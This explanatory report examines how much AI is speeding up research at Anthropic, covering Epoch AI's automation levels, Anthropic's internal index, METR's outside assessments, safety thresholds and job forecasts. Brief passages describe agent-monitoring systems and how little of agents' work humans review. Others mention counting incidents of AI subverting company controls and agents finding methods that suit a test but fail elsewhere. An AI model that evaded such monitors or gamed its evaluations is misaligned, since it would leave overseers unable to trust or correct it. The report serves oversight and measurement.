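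Anthropic adds that people who only set directions can steer far more research than before. If setting directions used to take 5% of a researcher's time, and Claude did everything else instantly, one person could direct 20 times as much work. But that person would need 20 times as many ideas worth testing, and enough chips to test them. Anthropic's argument is convincing against the view that AI barely helps, but less so against the view that people still determine how good the research is.

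### Epoch AI's six levels

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) to measure how much of the work Claude does. Epoch AI published the paper because forecasters were relying on rough proxies for the automation of research, such as computing power. Nobody knows how much computing power an AI needs to match a top researcher.

Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. Epoch AI objected that such tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

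Time horizons are also becoming difficult to measure. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI's alternative was to list the tasks that make up AI research and rate each one. Economists already do this for the wider economy with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, but its tasks are too broad for AI research. The first one it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. So Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories. One group of tasks covers watching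 training runs, catching problems as they appear and getting a run back to a healthy state.

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's results for its own research in August 2026.

| Level | What AI does | Share of the work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Adds nothing | Under 10% for levels 0, 1 and 2 together |
| 1: Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | |
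| 2: Assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | About 64% to 74% |
| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

Claude "leads" a task even when an engineer asks it to find out why a training run crashed and then approves the repair. In an incident that Anthropic described in June, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. A person noticed the problem and decided it was worth solving, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic estimated would normally take two or three days.

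Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and warned that its list of tasks could become outdated. For example, human researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI researchers may not need to, so a company could automate research without automating memo writing. If future AI systems make progress by methods unlike human research, a list of human tasks could miss most of that progress.

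### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published its results on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic will publish these measures regularly. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) noted that the results came days after Amodei had called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic wanted the public to know more of what those companies know about the speed of development.

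IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of which are at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then judged the level of automation.

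The February result makes it hard to treat Krieger's remark as evidence that AI was running research. People still led, or shared closely with AI, more than 99% of the work of improving the models in the same month that Claude could write nearly all the code for most products.

### Weighting and the February value

The meaning of 26% depends on how much each task counts. If Anthropic gave all 378 categories equal weight, Claude would lead about 98 of them. A category that includes choosing next year's research programme would then count the same as one that includes routine repairs. If the 98 categories were mostly short jobs, such as restarting failed runs, and took up 10% of staff hours, Claude would lead only 10% of the work by hours. Weighting by computing power could produce a much higher number, because one short job can control a very large training run.

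The February value is harder to interpret because the sampled tasks come from July. If Anthropic rated how staff had done those tasks in February, it needed equally good records from both months. Staff may have written less about their use of AI in February, which would make that month's work look less automated than it was. The July list would also leave out work that people had stopped doing by then, and include work that began only because Claude had made it easy.

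A fresh sample from February would avoid this problem, but the mix of tasks could have changed, so Claude's share could rise even if Claude led no additional type of task. Suppose Claude leads the repair of failed runs in both months, and the company has far more failed runs in July because it is doing more experiments. If each task counts equally, Claude's share goes up.

Using a cutoff can also exaggerate the change. Suppose 91% of the work was at level 3 in February and 9% was at level 2, and by August 26% of the work had moved from level 3 to level 4 while the rest stayed the same. The share that Claude leads would rise from zero to 26%, but the average level would rise only from 2.91 to 3.17. Many small improvements could produce this result if they moved many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at around the same time.

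Some of the rise is almost certainly real. Anthropic's staff gained access to much stronger models during these six months, and an increase from under 1% to 26% is too large to be only a difference in record-keeping. The increase is strong evidence that Claude took on more of the work, but it doesn't show that Claude became 26 times as useful or that research became 26% faster.

### Claude rating Claude

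Using Claude to rate its own contribution risks bias in its own favor, but a more serious problem is that both the investigator and the rater depend on what people and agents wrote down. Claude's sessions leave long records of every command, while a researcher may settle a project's direction in a ten-minute conversation that leaves no record. Even an impartial rater working from those documents could overestimate Claude's part.

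The two Claude models may also make the same mistake about what counts as leading. If the investigator describes a person's correction as minor, the rater has little basis for disagreeing. Separating the two roles guards against some careless errors, but it is a weaker check than a second opinion from someone who knows the work. Self-rating could also understate Claude's role, since the rater found no fully autonomous work and could have been too strict.

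Outsiders could check this with fairly little effort. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개* (2026), a summary for Korean programmers, lists two requirements for outside verification: a common method, and a check of the rater by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic could also pick 200 of the tasks at random and ask the people responsible for them to assign each a level without seeing Claude's rating. Frequent disagreement about levels 3 and 4 would make the 26% much less informative.

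Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor measures like these. It plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR has already assessed the company's pace of progress with unusual access, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

### Making training code faster

Tests can show what Claude is able to do under fixed conditions, whereas ratings describe how people use it. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original.

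In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A training run that originally took 520 minutes would take nearly three hours with Opus 4's version of the code and ten minutes with Mythos Preview's.

Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, and calls Claude superhuman at this part of research. That estimate covers a day's work at most, so it doesn't show how large a speedup people could reach in several weeks, though Claude's 52-fold speedup is much larger than fourfold.

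Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of its real training runs. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is. Engineers at an AI company have spent years improving the programs that train large models, so those programs should have far less room for improvement. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

The test also gives Claude the goal and a number that measures success. Research is often difficult because nobody has agreed on either. The CORE-Bench benchmark has a similar limitation. A model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results, which is useful work, but someone else has already chosen the question and found the answer. The best score rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the benchmark allows fifteen months later.

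### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. In Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took a detour that delayed the work. It showed Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

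Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of winning. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so the judge did not simply prefer whatever Claude suggested, although it could still have a smaller bias.

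The two results can be combined. Let *p* be the fraction of a researcher's decisions that are as weak as those in the first set, and suppose all the others are as strong as those in the second. Claude's suggestion would then be better in this fraction of cases:

0.64 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*).

If one in ten of the researcher's decisions is weak, Claude wins about 24% of the time. It wins more than half the time only if over two thirds are weak. Many real decisions are neither weak nor strong, and Anthropic didn't test those, so the calculation is only rough. It suggests that in early 2026 a researcher would have done worse by always following Claude's advice, but could have gained by asking for it when stuck.

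Anthropic uses the test mainly to compare models over time. An improvement of 13 percentage points in five months is substantial, but its size is uncertain because the test has only 129 moments. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a likely range of about 1 to 25 points. The real uncertainty may be smaller because both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic calls the result "an early signal" of better research judgment, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

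Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a narrower skill than choosing what to investigate. A wrong step may waste an afternoon, while choosing the wrong method for training a company's next model could waste six months. Decisions of the second kind are too rare for anyone to collect and score 129 of them.

### Agents studying weak supervisors

In the test closest to real research, a group of Claude agents carried out a whole project. They investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an important problem in AI safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them, and sharing their findings with each other. Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

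Anthropic scored the project on a scale with two fixed ends. At the bottom is the result that the weak supervisor would get alone. At the top is the result of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score is the part of the gap that a method recovers:

(result − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom).

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model, when well trained, answers 80%. A method that recovers a quarter of the gap would bring the strong model to 65% with training only from the weak supervisor.

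Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. In the example, the humans' score would correspond to about 64.6% correct answers and the agents' to about 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because they spent ten times as many total hours on the problem as two people working 40 hours each would. But agents can work in parallel and through the night, which is part of their practical advantage. At $22.50 per hour of running time, they would also cost less per hour than most AI researchers.

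Anthropic wrote that the agents designed every experiment themselves. This is good evidence that Claude can do more than write code for other people's experiments. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the problem was unusually well suited to automation because the agents could try many methods and see from a single number which ones worked. Most research questions have no such score, and someone has to decide what would count as progress.

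The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, possibly because the agents found methods that suited the test but were less useful elsewhere. Human researchers make the same mistake, and a method that works on small models often works less well on large ones. Even so, the 97% is a score on the test, not a measure of how close the agents came to solving the safety problem.

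### Completion rates for research tasks

A company could also measure research automation by how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For example, another AI company might find that its agents complete half of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

This company's 50% and Anthropic's 26% would have different denominators, so the higher figure would not show that the company had automated more of its research. The completion rate covers only the tasks that staff hand to agents, while Anthropic rates all the research and development it sampled. If the tasks handed over made up a third of the other company's research, agents would be doing about 17% of that research by completing half of them.

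A completion rate also sets a stricter standard for each task, because an agent has to finish without help, while Claude can lead a task at Anthropic with a person correcting it along the way. A high completion rate would still be compatible with Anthropic's finding of no autonomous work. Claude may complete many tasks in a category without help, but the category would fall short of level 5 if people usually have to step in.

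The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Staff hand over work that they think an agent can do, and they hand over harder work as the agents improve. For example, if the agents' success rate on a fixed set of tasks rose from 25% to 60%, but staff responded by giving them harder tasks of the same length, the measured rate might rise only to 50%. If staff instead learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, the measured rate would exaggerate the improvement.

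A 50% success rate would also leave a lot for people to do. Someone would need to step in about five times in a project of ten such tasks.

In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from the organisation. None met its standard for an employee. The result is weak evidence about engineering at Anthropic, because Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train the leading models. It is still a useful check, because Epoch AI is an employer that wasn't testing its own product.

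### Other ways to measure research automation

Chan and colleagues argue that no single number can show how much research AI has automated or what the consequences are. Most existing tests concern software engineering, and good scores don't translate directly into productivity. Even less evidence exists on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it does other research, or how often AI's errors escape human review. Chan and colleagues propose a set of measures with different weaknesses.

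One measure is how researchers spend their time. If people at Anthropic moved from writing code to choosing experiments, their calendars and time-tracking software should show it. The same records would help with Kwa's calculation of uplift. Chan and colleagues expect tracking time to take more effort than counting researchers or measuring computing power, and detailed monitoring of employees raises privacy problems.

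Another measure is the capital share, the part of a company's research spending that goes to things like chips instead of wages. It should rise if AI is replacing human work. A researcher who used $2,000 of AI a day would spend $500,000 over 250 working days, which is comparable to a high salary. But companies also buy chips to train larger models, so a rising capital share would not prove automation by itself.

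Chan and colleagues also suggest recording when companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. These records would be better evidence of who makes the decisions than any figure for the share of code AI writes. Approving a large training run may take a few minutes and involve no programming, but it matters more than thousands of small code fixes. A company could track the use of AI in such decisions alongside a list of the actions its AI systems are allowed to take.

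For oversight, they propose checking whether reviewers caught AI's errors in past work, and counting incidents in which AI systems subverted the company's controls. If high-stakes use and defects rose together, that would be a warning sign that someone tracking only one of them would miss. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

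Anthropic's September publication adopted some of these ideas. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those reached a person. People therefore examine very little of what the agents do. These figures don't measure how many dangerous actions both systems missed, and Park notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour.

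Anthropic also measured its use of computing power for one week in July. Safety research received 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-led work. Safety research often needs fewer chips than training a large model, so its share of the total effort could be higher than 6%. Anthropic values the measure partly because, as Wheatley reported, computing power is among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

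A commenter on Redwood Research's April post called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless as a measure, because AI changes what work a company does. Redwood's measure of labour acceleration avoids this problem, but company records don't show it, so it has to be estimated from surveys and experiments, which have the weaknesses already described.

A company could instead measure how good its models are becoming, regardless of who does the work. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that companies agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the company's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities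 for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out everything a model learns in later training, including much of its ability to write code. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while its models became much better at doing research.

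## Outside assessments of AI's effect on Anthropic's research

Nearly all the evidence about research inside Anthropic comes from Anthropic. The main exception comes from METR, which ran the developer trials and also examined the company's claims in 2026 using non-public records. In May it found that Anthropic had not properly supported its view that Claude posed little risk of automating research. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

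METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. On its website, METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models. METR needs these companies' cooperation for this kind of work, and they decide how much it sees.

### Anthropic's case in February

In the same month as Krieger's remark, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". The company worries that a group that could automate research might gain a great deal of power over everyone else. People could also lose control of what the research produced if the models doing it had dangerous goals. Automating AI research in particular could make AI advance much faster and bring other risks sooner.

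Anthropic believed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, or come very close, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. The same argument covered its other models because they were weaker.

Most of Anthropic's own tests had stopped supporting this argument. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of AI research problems. On a second set, which more closely resembled the work of Anthropic's researchers, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher if it scored below 0.6, so it could not use this test to rule that out for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 solved only about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in a public software test, but that test doesn't cover research. The argument therefore depended mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

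Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving. Its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so", but it had low confidence in this.

### METR's review in May

METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it a non-public document containing the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from tracking the pace of progress. METR could also use material from an earlier review, in which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto publication. It redacted nothing and let METR publish, but METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto.

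METR's most important objection, apart from those to the staff survey, was that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research rather than a large speedup. AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. METR gave the example of AI systems that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the direction. Progress could then become much faster, with many of the same dangers as full automation.

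Anthropic partly recognised this in its report. The report's recommendations for the whole industry describe a dangerous model as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. But most of the report's evidence concerned full automation, and its only direct evidence about acceleration was the estimate in which Anthropic had low confidence.

METR also wanted a reason to believe that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research, such as work on biological weapons. Anthropic had used the automation of AI research as an early warning for all fields. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it, and METR lacked the expertise to check.

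METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

The outside evidence is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It is weaker evidence on whether the model accelerated research, because work inside Anthropic could speed up without anyone outside noticing. METR had seen some of Anthropic's private data on acceleration, which made it less worried but did not settle the question. When METR rated each of Anthropic's claims, it agreed that full automation was out of reach and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether the first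 claim was enough to establish the second.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its count of the survey answers and to add the survey's word "modest" to its description of the improved tools the survey asked participants to imagine. Neither change would have answered the objection about acceleration. To address that objection, METR recommended tracking measures that give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's methods use computing power and how much the company spends on different parts of research.

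### The November assessment

METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

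The data included measurements from different stages of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, or without ever being released. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

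METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR team shared this view.

The published part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses test scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model does not have to take every test, so the index can compare models from different years. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

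Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then comparing their slopes. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the change and 19 points a year after it, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. METR's main estimate was also 1.9, but other ways of analysing the data produced quite different results.

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
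|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much. Difficulty has no natural unit, so the scale depends on an assumption about how far apart the easy and hard tests are. If the hardest tests are closer together in difficulty than assumed, the newest models have improved less than their scores suggest. Brinsa reported that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing this kind of assumption, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

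METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less specialised in doing well on tests than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would also exaggerate the change.

The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. This explanation no longer works well when the internal models are included. The newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

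Mowshowitz also noted that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. That makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

All these figures measure performance on tasks with clear answers. METR was uncertain how closely they reflect progress on less clearly defined work. Many of Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy for its newest models, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

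### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before, and the causes add together, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. At the lower pace of 1.3 times, the same share would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.24 times as fast. METR called its judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

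Other causes probably mattered more at first. METR thought they had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. This does not fully resolve Tadepalli's objection that AI's share may be below 50%, because a company can also use more computing power for experiments.

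One interview suggests that AI helps by making experiments faster to program. According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more.

Anthropic's staff also voted with emoji in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. In October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. It is even less reliable than the March survey, whose median answer was about 4, because people voted casually and in view of their colleagues.

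Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached a similar number with the same kind of calculation as Redwood Research. She estimated that research methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour, the labour must speed up by the square of this figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra thought the necessary speed-up might now be about 10 times.

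This is much higher than the uplift of around 2 that Anthropic's code output suggests for the second quarter of 2026. Under Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 2 would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. Uplift may have risen a lot by October, since staff had stronger models by then. If it did not, either AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes or these formulas underestimate how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. The emoji polls are consistent with Cotra's result but too unreliable to settle the question.

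According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers described "signs of life", early indications that this could change soon. The assessment is therefore mostly about people doing research faster with AI's help, which is consistent with Anthropic's September index, where no work reached the fully autonomous level.

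*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

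The missing evidence includes important measurements from inside the training process, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and forecasts. These data would best separate the effects of better methods from those of more computing power. METR also published no figures for how much AI had accelerated each stage of training. Readers can therefore examine the claim that Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but they have to take METR's word for much of the claim that AI is the cause.

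The redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Another careful group might have estimated AI's share at 40% or 90% from the same records.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to protect its commercial secrets. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

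METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic cancelled this part of the project midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The company's own figure of 6% for safety research therefore remains unverified.

METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. This second conflict could make METR too gentle about what Anthropic withheld, but neither is a reason to think that METR exaggerated the acceleration.

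### The August report and the threshold

Anthropic had published another risk report in August. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered the situation on 15 July, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review but had not. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its autumn project.

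In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also had, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private data that one early indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

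The difference between 1.97 and 2 is smaller than the margin of error in either number, but it mattered because a factor of 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic publicly said that it was below the threshold, but not how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

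The wording of that threshold has changed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of company policies, quotes the April 2026 version, under which Anthropic had to compare its progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The July version compares it with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If research would have slowed without AI because the easy improvements had run out, progress could be twice the expected rate without being twice the fastest earlier rate.

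METR's comparison period does not exactly match either version. It includes most of 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat, so METR may have understated AI's total effect. But if Anthropic had a slow stretch in that period, the average METR used was below Anthropic's best earlier rate, and doubling that average would not meet the July threshold.

Anthropic quickly changed its position, saying in an amended securities filing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news article on the filing, that the company had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if this became technically possible.

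On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Four days later Anthropic filed a second amendment saying that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

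These statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic could meet the threshold before releasing its next model if it expects that model to double the pace of progress. The November statement is therefore weaker evidence about the present than it first appears. It is partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published the data behind it.

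### February and the months after it

METR's finding that Opus 4.6 could not automate research applies directly to February, when Anthropic released that model. The assessments are much less informative about whether Claude was already speeding up progress that month.

The estimate of 1.9 covers the whole year from October 2025 to October 2026. If progress was 1.2 times as fast as before in the first four months and 2.25 times as fast in the other eight, the average would be 1.9. Claude could therefore have been writing nearly all of Anthropic's product code in February while AI research was going only slightly faster than before.

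Progress may have been faster than Anthropic realised. METR's analysis suggests that it sped up around October 2025, while Anthropic's best estimate in February was that progress had been steady. A few months of faster progress would have been hard to detect at the time. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so even a clear acceleration that winter would not show that Claude was responsible.

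New models also reflect work done months earlier. Staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, so much of the research behind it must have been done before Opus 4.6 came out. Mythos Preview's high scores are evidence of how productive Anthropic's researchers were during the winter and before, when they had weaker versions of Claude. Improvements that Opus 4.6 helped researchers find in February would have appeared in later models.

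The evidence that AI was causing a large acceleration is much better for the summer and autumn. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July, more than five months after Krieger's remark, and thought AI was the main cause by October. Monthly estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving would help show when AI's effect became large, but Anthropic's estimates of that progress are among the data it redacted.

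## Software jobs: Amodei's warnings and the employment record

Claude now does most of the programming at Anthropic, yet the company employs more engineers than ever. Amodei has warned since 2025 that AI could eliminate a large share of office jobs, and in 2026 he said it might soon do most of what software engineers do. US unemployment remains low, but young people are having more trouble getting jobs in occupations where AI is useful, and junior engineers make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's hires.

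### What Amodei predicted

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* published an interview in which Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The article named technology, finance, law and consulting as affected fields, so programmers were only part of the warning.

The unemployment figure is the more drastic part. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so 4% unemployment means about 7 million people out of work. That would rise to 17 million at 10% and 34 million at 20%.

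Amodei sounded more reassuring at the Dreamforce conference in October 2025, where he defended his forecast that AI would write 90% of code. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, he said that a company where AI writes that much of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", and might need more because each engineer could achieve more.

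Amodei made his most specific statement about programmers at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He said "I think… I don't know" before suggesting that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from start to finish, as Rahul M (2026) reported in *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* turned this into a forecast about employment, but Amodei had described what a model could do, and companies may take years to reorganise around a new ability.

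*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how his later statements went back and forth. In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. In May he said that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

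### How the statements fit together

Suppose a new feature used to take an engineer ten hours and now takes one, because Claude does the rest. The same team can now build ten times as many features. If the company wants only four times as many, it needs 40% of the engineers, and if it wants fifteen times as many, it has to hire more.

Demand can grow this much when something becomes cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found more uses for cheap steam power. Software may be similar, since many businesses want programs they currently can't afford.

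How much demand must grow to keep everyone busy depends on the true productivity gain. Amodei reportedly said at Dreamforce that Anthropic's teams were about ten times more productive, which would require ten times as much work worth doing. Two months earlier, the company's staff had estimated a gain of about 1.5 times, which would require only 50% more work.

Growing demand protects engineers only while some tasks still need a person. If the human part of each feature shrinks from one hour to six minutes, demand has to grow another tenfold to keep the same number of engineers employed. If no human work remains, extra demand creates work only for Claude. This matches the stages Amodei described to Patel in February, in which demand for engineers falls only in the last stage.

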